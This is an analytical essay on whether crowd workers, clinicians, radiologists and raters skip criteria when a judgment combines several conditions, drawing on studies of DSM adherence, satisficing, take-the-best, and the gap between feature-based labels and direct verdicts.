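The table treats the reported times as averages, but they are medians, which can't be added this way. If 60 of 100 texts need both checks, the median text is one of those 60. If those 60 all took equally long, the median for a valid short-circuit would be the same as for full checking, which is at least 36 seconds in Verification. That would make 23 seconds look more suspicious. But people's times vary, and the median would fall to 23 seconds if the 40 early rejections and 10 of the other 60 texts took less time than that. Whether this happened depends on the spread of the times, which can't be worked out from the medians.

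The even split is also doubtful. The split in Inequality was far from even, and an even one may have been hard to achieve in Verification, where the two criteria are closely connected. A worker can highlight a passage that gives the right answer and still choose the wrong one, but this may not happen often. If almost every text that met the easy criterion also met the hard one, only about 40 in 100 would need both checks. A valid short-circuit would then take 21 to 25 seconds on average, so workers could average the observed 23 seconds without skipping any necessary checks.

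The median time for the whole question was higher with the 80-20 mix, rising from 23 to 34 seconds in Exergames and from 26 to 33 in Inequality. Short-circuiting should have lowered it, because the 80-20 mix contains more texts that fail and so gives workers more chances to stop early. Perhaps it takes longer to establish that something is missing from a text than to find it. The texts and workers also differed between the two mixes, and either could have affected the times. If a change of workers alone can shift the median by 7 to 11 seconds, it could also account for much of the 13-second gap between the whole question and either part in Verification.

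Different people answered the whole question and the part questions, so the experiment never compared the same person's times on both. The server assigned workers fairly, and the researchers ran the versions at the same time and balanced the workers' countries. But between 18 and 73 per cent of workers then quit during training after a quick look at the task, and the figure was never below 50 per cent for those given both part questions. One of the single-question versions always kept the most people.

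The group had already seen uneven dropout in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Ramírez, Baez and colleagues, 2019), which tested whether highlighting useful passages helps crowd workers classify documents. With six documents on a page instead of three, 23 per cent of the workers assigned to plain documents took the task, compared with 41 per cent of those who saw highlights. The group warned that the workers who stayed with the plain documents might be more committed, which would bias the comparison of accuracy. Uneven dropout could bias a comparison of speed in the same way. The training page may have made dropout more uneven, because workers with two-part questions had to get six answers right on it instead of three.

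### Workers were probably skimming whatever the question

None of the median times was long enough to read a whole text. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. The texts were longer than 230 words, so reading one at that speed would take more than 58 seconds. The longest median was 54 seconds, for workers who answered both part questions. Many of the workers were probably reading in a second language, since about 90 per cent of Toloka's workers came from Russian-speaking countries, though the researchers made sure that a third of the contributions came from outside Russia and Ukraine.

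The pay also suited skimming. Workers earned 9 to 21 cents per page of three texts. At the researchers' target of $7.50 an hour, that covers 14 to 34 seconds per text.

In the highlighting study, workers without highlights took a median of 13 seconds to decide whether an abstract involved older adults, but 33 seconds to decide whether it involved technology for online social interaction. Ramírez and colleagues thought the question about age was quicker because workers could scan for words such as "older adults" or for an age. Across the datasets, workers took at most 1 to 5 seconds longer on documents that were more than three times as long.

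The time for a part question may therefore depend mostly on how long the worker searches for clues. Someone asked only the hard question may search longer, even in a text that plainly fails the easy criterion, because they have no other criterion to judge by. Someone asked the whole question may skim the text once and answer from an overall impression. That would also be fast, even though the worker may have considered both criteria instead of stopping after one.

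The script's timing method could add further noise. In the highlighting study, it measured time using workers' clicks on the answers and, for the first document on a page, when the page loaded. If the later experiment used the same method, a worker who read all three texts before answering would seem to have spent a long time on the first and hardly any on the others.

### The mistakes would be better evidence

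If workers check only the easy criterion, most of their false accepts should be texts that fail only the hard one. Ramírez and colleagues don't break the errors down by failed criterion in the main text of their paper, and F1 scores can't show the breakdown. They released datasets from the experiment, so other researchers may be able to count these errors without recruiting new workers.

Ramírez's doctoral thesis, *Strategies for addressing performance concerns and bias* (2021), includes the experiment as a chapter and repeats the sentence about short-circuiting unchanged. It lists the restriction to two criteria as a limitation and proposes algorithms that learn how to split complex questions, but its plans for future work don't include testing whether workers skip criteria.

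## Do trained professionals also skip criteria, and why would anyone?

The crowd workers in the experiment by Ramírez and colleagues read unfamiliar texts for a few cents a page. Psychiatrists and clinical psychologists have years of training, know their patients and work with written rules. If they skip criteria too, low pay and lack of skill can't fully explain why people do it.

Many clinicians use the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), published by the American Psychiatric Association. Since its third edition in 1980, the manual has listed criteria for each disorder and stated how many a patient must meet. The editions of the 1980s required five of eight criteria for borderline personality disorder, a lasting pattern of unstable moods, relationships and self-image. This is an "at least m of n" rule, so without checking the rest, a clinician can diagnose the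 disorder once the patient has met five criteria or rule it out once the patient has failed four.

### Clinicians' diagnoses and the manual's rules

*An Investigation of Adherence to Diagnostic Criteria* (Morey and Ochoa, 1989) compared clinicians' diagnoses with the ones the manual's rules would give. Each of 291 psychiatrists and psychologists described a patient with a personality disorder and stated the diagnosis. They then went through a shuffled list of 166 symptoms of the eleven personality disorders and ticked those the patient had. A computer program applied the manual's rules to the ticked symptoms.

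Blashfield and Herkov repeated the study with the revised manual of 1987 in *Investigating Clinician Adherence to Diagnosis by Criteria* (1996). Their clinicians described 320 patients. Each clinician had spent at least ten hours with the patient they described and couldn't consult the manual while ticking the list.

Both studies measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

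kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The table shows the results for some of the disorders, as reproduced in Intoccia (2001), *Literature Size Related to Diagnostic Inaccuracy of Personality Disorders*.

| Personality disorder | Clinicians' diagnoses, 1996 | Diagnoses by the rule, 1996 | Kappa, 1989 | Kappa, 1996 |
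|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 102 | 85 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Antisocial | 24 | 20 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Narcissistic | 64 | 69 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Obsessive-compulsive | 60 | 38 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Dependent | 61 | 57 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Schizoid | 22 | 57 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| All eleven (total, or mean kappa) | 510 | 584 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

A mean kappa of 0.40 is poor, but kappa corrects for chance agreement, so it doesn't mean that clinicians broke the rule in 60 per cent of cases. If the table covers all 320 patients, the kappas and totals can be used to estimate how often the clinician and the rule agreed. They agreed on about 85 per cent of patients for borderline disorder and about 84 per cent for schizoid disorder, a pattern of detachment from other people. The kappas are far apart because schizoid diagnoses were rarer, so chance alone would give 78 per cent agreement, compared with 58 per cent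 for borderline.

The mistakes also went in opposite directions for the two disorders. About 33 of the 102 patients with a borderline diagnosis didn't have enough criteria ticked for it, while clinicians missed about 16 patients who did. With schizoid disorder, clinicians missed about 43 of the 57 patients who had enough criteria ticked and gave the diagnosis wrongly to only about 8.

The borderline figures are what one would expect if some clinicians made the diagnosis before they had counted five criteria. The schizoid figures look more as though many clinicians never considered that disorder. Across all eleven disorders, clinicians made fewer diagnoses than the rules called for, so diagnosing too soon can't have been their only error. *Differences Between Clinical and Research Practices in Diagnosing Borderline Personality Disorder* found that even borderline disorder was diagnosed more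 often when interviewers worked through set questions than in routine interviews. Clinicians in the earlier studies tended to overdiagnose it, perhaps because they had chosen patients in whom they already saw a personality disorder.

### One striking symptom

Suicidal threats and gestures were the symptom that best predicted overdiagnosis of borderline disorder in the 1989 study. In the 1996 study, recurrent suicidal gestures, unstable moods and self-damaging impulsiveness predicted it. In both studies, clinicians were more likely to miss the disorder in patients who met the rule without suicidal gestures. Morey and Ochoa concluded that clinicians give some symptoms extra weight, although the manual requires them to count all symptoms equally.

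Part of this result could arise even if clinicians gave no symptom special weight. A patient with four of the eight symptoms is easier to mistake for a borderline patient than one with none, so any symptom on the list should predict overdiagnosis to some extent. Suicidal behaviour predicted it better than the other symptoms did in 1989, which is stronger evidence of special weight.

Other predictors had nothing to do with the criteria. In the 1989 study, less experienced clinicians applied the borderline label too readily, and clinicians tended to overdiagnose poorer patients and underdiagnose wealthier ones. Income isn't one of the eight criteria, so stopping the count too soon wouldn't by itself explain why it affected diagnoses.

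The checklist also shows that most clinicians could say afterwards whether the patient had the symptoms they supposedly skipped. They may have noticed every symptom and then diagnosed from an overall impression. The diagnosis and the checklist weren't independent either, because a clinician who has just written "borderline" may be more willing to tick borderline symptoms. This halo effect, in which an overall impression influences ratings of its parts, would make agreement with the rule look better than it was.

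Another possibility is that clinicians mixed up which symptom belongs to which disorder. In *Face validity of the DSM-III-R personality disorders*, psychiatrists and psychologists received the 142 criteria in scrambled order and had to assign each to its disorder. The average clinician got 66 per cent right. Several pairs of disorders, such as avoidant and dependent, have criteria with similar meanings. A clinician could consider every symptom carefully and still choose the wrong diagnosis.

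Morey and Benson (2016), in *An Investigation of Adherence to Diagnostic Criteria, Revisited*, applied the rules of the manual's fourth edition to 337 clinicians' descriptions of patients. They still found a mismatch, and their results were largely consistent with the earlier ones. Clinicians agreed with the rules about as well as two clinicians commonly agree with each other.

That comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because two clinicians may interview a patient differently and hear different things, whereas here the same person made the diagnosis and ticked the criteria. But clinicians disagree a good deal even with identical information. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) gave written cases to 1,038 doctors in 19 countries. Two doctors who read the same case chose the same diagnosis only about 55 per cent of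 the time, and experience made no significant difference. The same difficulty in interpreting symptoms may explain some of the gap between clinicians and the manual.

### How often do clinicians go through the criteria?

Researchers have surveyed clinicians about this directly, though the results depend on clinicians reporting their own habits accurately. *Frequency of Diagnostic Classification Systems' Usage by Mental Health Professionals* (Vrigkou, Stamatakis and Umla-Runge, 2022) combined nine surveys with 10,388 participants and found that 69 per cent used a diagnostic manual often or always, but that figure could include clinicians who only look up a code for an insurance form. *Do mental health professionals use diagnostic classifications the way we think they do?* (First, Rebello and colleagues, 2018) separated these uses. Of 1,764 clinicians in 92 countries, 68 per cent often or routinely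 used a manual for administration or billing, and 57 per cent often or routinely went through the criteria systematically to see whether they applied to a patient.

Doctors who aren't psychiatrists seem to check diagnostic criteria much less often than psychiatrists do. Zimmerman and Galione (2010), in *Psychiatrists’ and Nonpsychiatrist Physicians’ Reported Use of the DSM-IV Criteria*, surveyed doctors at American conferences about major depression, which the DSM-IV defines as at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest. About 61 per cent of the 291 psychiatrists said that more than three-quarters of the time they determined whether patients met the criteria. Only 18 per cent of the 40 other physicians said the same, and 45 per cent said they did it less than a quarter of the time. The psychiatrists who reported using the criteria least were the oldest, with an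 average age of 62. Zimmerman and Galione suggest that psychiatrists who trained before 1980 may never have accepted the method.

Zimmerman and Galione describe an experiment that observed doctors instead of asking them what they did. Gerrity and colleagues sent two actors, unannounced, to primary care doctors to play patients with major depression. The doctors asked about at least five of the nine criteria in only a third of the visits. After an education programme, they did so in 70 per cent.

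A doctor who assesses only four criteria can't establish that a patient meets five. So in most of the ordinary visits, the doctors either left the question open or answered it without enough information to apply the rule. Only those who went on to diagnose depression were checking partially, and the figures don't show how many did. Some doctors may have planned to ask more at the next appointment.

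Many doctors don't remember the criteria well enough to check them. In a survey of 2,500 Australian general practitioners, only a quarter listed at least five of the nine symptoms when asked which ones they used to diagnose depression. In another study, psychiatry and psychology residents did better than medical residents, but there were four criteria that fewer than half of them listed. A doctor who leaves out a criterion because she has forgotten it isn't doing so to save effort, and paying her more for careful diagnoses wouldn't help her remember it.

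### Radiologists who find one abnormality and miss another

A radiologist who only has to say whether an X-ray is normal can stop at the first abnormality, because the question has an OR rule. But she usually has to report every abnormality, so she can't stop at the first. Radiologists call it "satisfaction of search" when finding one abnormality makes them more likely to miss another. The name suggests that they feel satisfied and stop looking.

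In *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology* (1990), Berbaum and colleagues added simulated lung nodules to patients' chest X-rays and found that radiologists were worse at detecting the other abnormalities on the same films.

A quarter of a century later, Berbaum and colleagues tried again with digital images in *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*. Twenty radiologists read 64 chest images twice, once with an added nodule and once without. Half the images contained some other abnormality. This time the nodule did not significantly change how accurately the radiologists distinguished images with another abnormality from images without one (p = 0.93). It made them more reluctant to report a further abnormality (p < 0.001), which lowered both correct reports and false alarms. But they spent about as long on each image with the nodule as without it, so there was no sign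 that they had cut the search short.

After reporting the nodule, the radiologists seem to have wanted stronger evidence before reporting another finding. Their reports would have had the same kind of omission if they had never looked at the rest of the image, so a missed finding doesn't prove that someone stopped early, even in the field that gave this error its name. Berbaum and colleagues thought the effect had changed since radiologists worked with film, but couldn't say why.

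### Theories of stopping early

Psychologists and economists have several explanations for why people use less information than they could, and these lead to different predictions about which criterion people will skip.

Herbert Simon's satisficing, the explanation that writers on shortcuts cite most readily, fits partial checking least well. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes someone selling a house who accepts the first offer above a set price instead of waiting to compare every possible offer. Simon introduced the word "satisfice" for this kind of choice in *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956). When options have several features, Simon's chooser can set a minimum for each feature and take the first option that meets them all. This is an AND rule, and she applies it in full but leaves the remaining options unexamined. If good options are hard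 to find, she may lower her minimums, but she still checks each one.

Jon Krosnick applied the idea to survey answers in *Response Strategies for Coping with the Cognitive Demands of Attitude Measures in Surveys* (1991). Careful respondents work out what the question means, search their memories, combine what they find into a judgement and then choose an answer. Weak satisficing means doing all of this less thoroughly, while strong satisficing means skipping the searching and combining and picking an answer that merely looks reasonable, such as "agree" or "don't know". Krosnick expected more satisficing when the question is harder and when the respondent is less able or less motivated.

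When a judgement has several criteria, a weak satisficer would skip whichever one takes longest to find or comes to mind last. For the screener who reads about older adults, that is the country in the methods section. A strong satisficer would check neither criterion, and her errors needn't be on near-miss papers. However, Krosnick was writing about attitudes, which have no right answer to compare with.

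Amos Tversky's *Elimination by Aspects* (1972) describes how people choose one option out of several. They pick a feature, with more important features more likely to come first, drop every option that lacks it, and repeat with another feature until one option is left. For example, someone choosing a paper to present to colleagues might drop the papers that aren't about older adults, then those more than five years old. If only one is left, she presents it without checking where the study took place.

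Under an AND rule, each of her eliminations is a valid short-circuit. The problem is that she accepts the last paper only because she has eliminated the others. She usually skips the less important criteria, but the order is partly random, so she may skip different ones on another day. The theory applies less directly when a screener judges one paper at a time, because there are no other papers to eliminate.

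In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (1996), Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein argued that ignoring information can be accurate as well as quick. Their method, take-the-best, uses one clue at a time. To guess which of two German cities has more inhabitants, a person starts with the most reliable clue, such as whether either city is the national capital. If that clue favours one city, she picks it and stops; otherwise she moves to the next most reliable clue. In computer simulations with 83 cities, this method did about as well as multiple regression, a standard statistical technique that weighs all the clues together.

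In take-the-best, people skip the less reliable clues once a better one separates the options. Whether skipping them can change the answer depends on the weights. If three yes-or-no clues deserve weights of 4, 2 and 1, the first outweighs the other two combined, so stopping there is a valid short-circuit. If all three deserve equal weight, the remaining two could reverse the choice. Even then they often won't, because good clues tend to agree. For example, a national capital is also likely to have a university and a major football team.

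John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson treated the choice of method as a trade-off between effort and accuracy. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1988), they broke each method down into small mental steps, such as reading a value or comparing two, and counted the steps to measure effort. They measured accuracy by how much of the possible gain over a random choice the method achieved:

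relative accuracy = (value of the choice − value of a random choice) / (value of the best choice − value of a random choice)

In simulations, methods that used only part of the information could beat weighing all of it when time was short, because there often wasn't time to finish weighing everything. People behaved accordingly. Under time pressure they first worked faster, then concentrated on the more important attributes, and under severe pressure switched to a simpler method. When people ignore an attribute in this way, researchers who study choices between products or policies call it attribute non-attendance.

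This account predicts that people will skip more when time is short or when one criterion matters much more than the rest, and less when mistakes have consequences for them. A crowd worker immediately notices the effort of another check, but she may never learn that she wrongly accepted a paper. Someone who skips the hard criterion may therefore think the saved effort is worth the risk of error, and have no experience that shows otherwise.

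In all these accounts, a person may know that she has left something out. But *Representativeness Revisited* (2002), by Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick, proposes a process that people may not notice. In attribute substitution, a person who faces a hard question answers an easier, related one without realising that she has changed the question. One of their examples is a survey that asked students how happy they were and how many dates they had recently had. The answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but the correlation rose to 0.66 when the dating question came first, as though many students had used their love life to judge their happiness as a whole.

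According to Kahneman and Frederick, this happens when the real question is hard to answer, a related answer comes to mind easily, and the person doesn't stop to correct it. A clinician asked whether a patient meets five of eight criteria might instead answer whether the patient resembles other borderline patients she has treated. Recurrent suicidal gestures are alarming and easy to remember, so they could dominate that impression. She would then skip counting the criteria and overlook any that contribute little to the resemblance.

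The borderline results fit this explanation, but they would also fit a clinician who deliberately put the most important symptom first. Neither study varied how memorable or important a symptom was, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations. The suggestion that crowd workers concentrate on the simpler criteria fits Krosnick's account, and the trade-off between effort and accuracy, better than Tversky's theory, which considers how important a criterion is but not how difficult it is to judge.

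### Is skipping a sensible saving or a failure to follow instructions?

The best argument for skipping criteria is that symptoms overlap. Zimmerman and Galione describe a shorter definition of depression that uses only symptoms of mood and thinking, leaving out bodily ones such as poor sleep. It agreed closely with the full definition in two samples of patients, and other researchers confirmed this in an Australian national survey. If a doctor can leave out several of the nine criteria and nearly always reach the same conclusion, it is hard to fault her for doing so when she is busy. But the shorter definition was still a rule, with a cutoff that the researchers had set to agree with the full definition as often as possible. A doctor who leaves out whichever symptoms she happens to forget can't count on the same agreement.

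Psychiatry residents in Rio de Janeiro made diagnoses that largely agreed with the written criteria, without checking each criterion. In *Kappa accuracy of prototypical diagnosis and ICD-10 criteria for mental disorders*, Rocha Neto, Cavalcanti and Telles Correia (2022) asked them to compare their usual diagnoses with the World Health Organization's ICD-10 criteria. For 146 patients, agreement (kappa) was 0.77 overall but 0.58 for personality disorders. Only three of the thirty residents took part, and each checked their own diagnoses, which may have encouraged them to confirm those diagnoses.

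Some researchers would have clinicians stop counting symptoms. In *A Prototype Approach to Personality Disorder Diagnosis*, clinicians instead rated how well a patient matched a description of a typical case. Their ratings predicted outcomes about as well as symptom counts did, and they found the method easier. But they were deliberately judging the overall match, with a full description in front of them, so this isn't evidence that one striking symptom is enough for a diagnosis.

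The risk of skipping criteria also depends on the patients. Zimmerman and Galione point out that checking may not seem worthwhile in a clinic where at least 90 per cent of depressed patients meet the criteria for major depression. A doctor who gave all of them the diagnosis would be wrong about at most one in ten. HealthDay's *Depression Overdiagnosed, Overtreated in the Community* reports an analysis by Ramin Mojtabai of 5,639 Americans whose clinicians had identified them as depressed in the past year. In a structured interview, only 38 per cent met the criteria for major depression in that year. Some of the others may have remembered their symptoms differently by then, or had milder depression that their doctors thought worth treating. Still, a doctor who diagnosed major depression in everyone in this group without checking would have been wrong about most of them.

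Results from a five-year study also cast doubt on the diagnoses that clinicians make unaided. *Convergent and Incremental Predictive Validity of Clinician, Self-Report, and Structured Interview Diagnoses* (Samuel, Sanislow and colleagues, 2013) followed patients to compare how well different kinds of personality disorder diagnosis predicted what happened to them.

The two readings differ in whether they treat a criterion as a clue to the answer or as a requirement. In take-the-best, being a capital is a clue to a city's size but doesn't determine it. A clinician may likewise see suicidal gestures as a clue to an underlying disorder, and whether she is wrong to depart from the manual then depends on what the diagnosis is supposed to capture. The screener can't make that argument about the country, because the reviewers asked for studies of older people living in Africa. The trial from the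 Portuguese care homes doesn't qualify, however closely age and country go together in the rest of the search results.

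## Is a whole verdict that differs from its parts always a shortcut?

The screener's criteria leave her little room for judgement, because a trial either took place in Africa or it didn't. Many rules are vaguer. Suppose a landlord bans large dogs and hires someone to check photographs of tenants' pets. When he asks her whether a certain spaniel is large, she says yes, but when he asks whether it breaks the rule, she says no. She may have forgotten about size the second time, or she may believe both answers.

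Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found a gap of this kind in judgments of photographs and comments. They wrote rules for four settings, each with three features, and any one feature was enough to break the rule (an OR rule). The raters were 3,373 people on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform, Mechanical Turk. Each setting had 2,000 objects, and 20 people judged each object in each version of the task.

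One group answered a question about each of three features and never saw the rule. The researchers applied the rule to each person's answers. Another group read the rule, said whether the object broke it, and then gave reasons for their verdict by marking which features were present. In the table, the gap is the percentage of people whose feature answers implied a violation, minus the percentage who reported one directly.

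| Setting | Features that break the rule | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing in an office or school | high skin exposure; text or images; short shorts or skirt | under 8 points |
| School meals | high sugar; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs in an apartment building | large; not well groomed; appears aggressive | 15 to 20 points |
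| Comments in an online forum | negative about race, religion and similar traits; threatening; obscene | under 8 points |

When the researchers tested each meal and comment separately, the two groups' verdicts differed significantly on 37.8 per cent of the meals but only 3.5 per cent of the comments. The share for meals is large, because with 20 raters in each group, a difference has to be roughly 20 to 30 percentage points to count as significant. But chance alone could produce 3.5 per cent at the threshold the researchers used (p ≤ 0.05), so the evidence for a gap in the comments comes from the average over all 2,000, which was significant.

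Disagreement was greatest on contentious objects, defined as those where at least 20 per cent of the feature group disagreed with the rest. Among contentious meals, 63 per cent received significantly different verdicts. The researchers also picked objects in which at least one feature could arguably be present, so the gap might well be smaller in an ordinary batch.

### Did the feature group simply lack context?

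A skirt that is short for an office may not be short for a nightclub. To test whether context explained the gap, a third group answered the feature questions with some context but still without the rule. They heard, for example, that the researchers wanted to know whether the clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting", or whether the dogs would be out of place in small indoor spaces.

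The gap remained in all four settings. For meals and dogs, where the gap was largest, the context made no significant difference to the feature group's answers. For comments, the context increased the share of objects with significantly different verdicts from about 4 to 10 per cent. Perhaps raters who had just read that comments should be respectful became quicker to see a threat or an obscenity.

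So adding a sentence of context doesn't eliminate the gap. But these raters still didn't know that a yes would count against anyone, and that may be the context that matters.

### Models trained on the two sets of labels

Balagopalan and colleagues trained one set of models on the labels implied by feature answers and another on direct verdicts, then tested both against direct verdicts on new objects. Models trained on the implied labels were less accurate and more often reported a violation where people had not. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20 to 40 per cent of the training labels, or from throwing away 50 to 95 per cent of the data. For comments, switching to direct verdicts improved accuracy by 5.5 per cent, while switching to a larger language model improved it by 2.1 per cent.

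These comparisons treat the direct verdict as the right answer. If the raters who gave it had overlooked fried food and slogans on T-shirts, a model that correctly found them would have scored lower. The results therefore show that the two kinds of label aren't interchangeable, but which kind a project should use depends on why they differ.

Developers still build labels from features. In *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for systems that block images, annotators (apparently AI models) record facts such as whether an image contains real weapons, and a program applies each policy to those facts. When a label changes between two policies, anyone can see which part of the policy caused the change. But the method depends on the assumption that Balagopalan and colleagues questioned.

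### Judging the whole, or giving the benefit of the doubt?

Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that judging a violation is a holistic process that can't be neatly divided into finding the facts and applying a rule to them. They point out that juries don't usually report their findings of fact before their verdict, and that US Supreme Court justices vote on the outcome before one of them writes the reasons. They say it is an open question whether the facts or the verdict should come first when the facts are ambiguous.

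They also offer a more specific suggestion, which is that raters gave the object the benefit of the doubt. A mistake about a feature merely describes the world wrongly, but a mistaken finding of violation could harm someone. A rater who cares about this should report a violation only if her confidence exceeds a threshold:

threshold = cost of a false accusation / (cost of a false accusation + cost of a missed violation)

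If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. If a false accusation is twice as bad as the other mistake, the threshold rises to 67 per cent. Someone who is 60 per cent sure that the spaniel counts as large should then say yes to the question about size and no to the question about the rule. She has checked everything, and her two answers don't conflict.

The paper presents these ideas together, but they have different consequences. A rater who gives the benefit of the doubt can still check the features one by one and apply the rule exactly, as long as she demands more certainty about each feature. Her feature answers would then be stricter too, and people were in fact less likely to mark 11 of the 12 features as present when they were judging violations. If this accounts for the whole gap, a project can keep its part questions as long as it tells raters what their answers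 are for. But if the verdict depends on something beyond the features, no set of questions about the features will reproduce it.

The pattern across settings fits poorly with the idea that raters wanted to avoid harming someone. The gaps were smaller for the dress code and the forum's guidelines, where a violation reflects on the person in the photograph or the commenter, than for meals and dogs. But the meal and dog settings also had the vaguest features. "Large", "not well groomed" and "a significant amount" leave plenty of room for doubt, while it is easy to tell whether a T-shirt has writing on it.

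In the MIT News article *Study*, Zewe quotes Balagopalan as saying that the team "didn't explicitly test why this happens". The team hoped to repeat the work with experts such as doctors or lawyers.

### Did raters stop looking too soon?

Partial checking would also lead to fewer reported violations. If a rater looks for fried food, sees none and answers "no violation", she misses the sugary cereal.

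She might miss it even if she doesn't stop early, because looking for several things at once is hard. *Attentional Control via Parallel Target-Templates in Dual-Target Search* (Barrett and Zobay, 2014) found that people were slower and less accurate when they searched for two targets together than when they searched for one. The targets were simple shapes that differed in orientation, so the finding may not apply to photographs of lunch.

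The lower feature ratings fit early stopping better than they first seem to. A rater who just said "no violation" may answer no to all three features to avoid contradicting herself. A rater who correctly reported a violation because of fried food may mark only that feature and ignore the sugar, since she already has her reason. That omission would lower the feature ratings even though her short-circuit was valid and her verdict correct.

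Other evidence counts against early stopping as the main cause. The verdict and the three feature questions were on the same screen, so a rater who had forgotten about sugar would see the question about it before submitting her answer. In a separate check on a sample of the objects, Balagopalan and colleagues found no significant difference between verdicts given before the feature questions and verdicts given after them. If raters had been overlooking features, answering all three questions first should have helped them find more violations. Some raters may have answered the feature questions carelessly too, in which case the questions didn't make them check.

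Early stopping should cause the most trouble with features that take effort to find, such as a veiled threat in a long comment. The size of a dog is hard to miss, so early stopping is a poor explanation for a gap that was more than twice as large for dogs as for some other objects.

The raters judging violations took longer overall, but this is weak evidence that they were careful, because they had to read a rule and answer four questions instead of three.

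### Did mistakes pile up in the feature answers?

The group that never saw the rule had three chances to report a feature that wasn't there, and under an OR rule one such error was enough to imply a violation. Errors accumulate this way whenever a project combines part answers, so there would be a gap even if both groups were equally careful and used the same standards.

To produce a gap of 20 points, the slips would have to be fairly common. Suppose that none of the objects really breaks the rule, and that raters get any question wrong with the same probability, e. The gap is then:

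1 − (1 − e)³ − e

This reaches 20 points when e is about 12 per cent. If half the objects really have one of the features, e must be about 23 per cent. Such rates would be high for a question about writing on a T-shirt, but they are quite possible for a question about whether a dog looks aggressive, which may have no right answer.

However, combining answers doesn't change the answers themselves, so if accumulation were the only cause, both groups would have marked each feature equally often. If the features were also independent, the chance of at least 11 out of 12 differences going in the observed direction would be about 0.3 per cent. The true chance is higher because features in the same setting share raters and objects. Accumulation alone is still an unlikely explanation, although it could account for part of the gap.

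Someone with the raw labels could work out how much of the gap comes from marking features less often, because the raters who judged violations also answered the feature questions. Suppose the other group's feature answers imply violations in 60 per cent of cases, the violation group's own feature answers imply 48 per cent, and their direct verdicts give 43 per cent. Of the 17-point gap, 12 points would then come from the violation group marking features less often. Only the other 5 could come from slips that add up, or from raters who recognise a feature and still don't think the rule has been broken.

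### Good reasons for a verdict to depart from its parts

People sometimes accept all the facts that show a rule was broken, yet deny that anyone broke it. In *Excuse Validation*, Turri and Blouw told participants about a driver whose faulty speedometer showed 55 miles per hour, the speed limit, while she was doing 60. The analysis included only people who had correctly answered questions about the limit and her speed. Across this and four similar stories, about half denied that the behaviour was in any sense incorrect. Another experiment asked more simply whether she "broke the rules", and the result was much the same.

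When the story gave no good excuse, 95 to 100 per cent said that the person had broken the rules. Turri and Blouw think that participants wanted to avoid blaming someone who had done nothing blameworthy. People did better when they could answer that the driver had broken the rule "unintentionally". The people counted in the first experiment had just stated the speed correctly, so they hadn't overlooked it. A dog or a school lunch has no excuse in this sense, so the result applies to the rating study only by analogy. It does show that a mismatch between facts and verdict can arise without a skipped check.

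A rule may also fail to mention something the rater knows. Legal philosophers have argued about this since 1958, when Lon Fuller asked whether a rule against vehicles in a park would forbid a war memorial made from a truck. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested such cases on 115 people. In one, a restaurant bans dogs to prevent disturbance. Participants judged an unruly dog, a well-trained guide dog, a naughty monkey and a dinner with no animals. The rule's wording and its purpose both influenced whether participants thought someone had broken it, and the same was true of the language models in the study.

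A rater who lets the guide dog in has checked the criterion and found it met. Whether she is right depends on what the labels are for. Her verdict is better than the one implied by "Is there a dog?" if the owner wants to know what customers would consider fair, but it is a mistake if he wants a list of every dog. Developers can add exceptions as extra features, but only the ones they foresee. *PolicyShiftGuard*, for example, records whether an image has a medical context.

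Some criteria can also matter more than others. A mild swear word and a death threat both break the forum's rule, but a rater may think only the threat is serious enough to remove. Her verdict departs from the written rule, but perhaps the rule should have included a minimum level of severity.

Doubts about several features can also add up. If a rater thinks each of three independent features is 40 per cent likely to be present, she should answer no when asked about each one separately. But the chance that at least one is present is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 per cent, so under an OR rule she should report a violation. The whole verdict is better than the combined parts because her yes-or-no answers leave out how likely she thought each feature was. This would have made direct verdicts harsher, so it can't explain why Balagopalan and colleagues found them more lenient.

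Factors outside the rule can also distort a verdict. In a pilot for *PAM* (2025), which trains filters to follow written policies, human raters tended to confuse a response's general quality with whether it complied with the policy. They also marked responses down for badly worded prompts. To address this halo effect, the researchers answered raters' questions and gave feedback throughout the study.

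Judging the parts separately isn't always more accurate, even when the question has a right answer. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compared language models that judged whether reference material supported a whole answer with models that first split the answer into claims. Judging the whole was more accurate by 7 to 16 percentage points on one dataset and by 2 to 7 on another. On a third, splitting was at least as accurate for every model. The study tested language models rather than people, and they checked for support rather than violations.

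### Clinicians who match patients to a typical case

The same reasons could justify some of the gap between clinicians' diagnoses and the manual's rules. A clinician may consider recurrent suicidal gestures more informative than another symptom on the list. She may know a patient's history from many hours of conversation. She may also discount unstable moods in someone going through a divorce, even though she would tick that symptom on a checklist.

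Accumulated errors could also matter, mostly for patients near the cutoff. If a patient has four of the eight borderline symptoms and the clinician has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly ticking each of the other four, the patient reaches five ticks 34 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). A patient with none of the symptoms would almost never reach five. So when the checklist gives a diagnosis that the clinician didn't, the checklist may be wrong.

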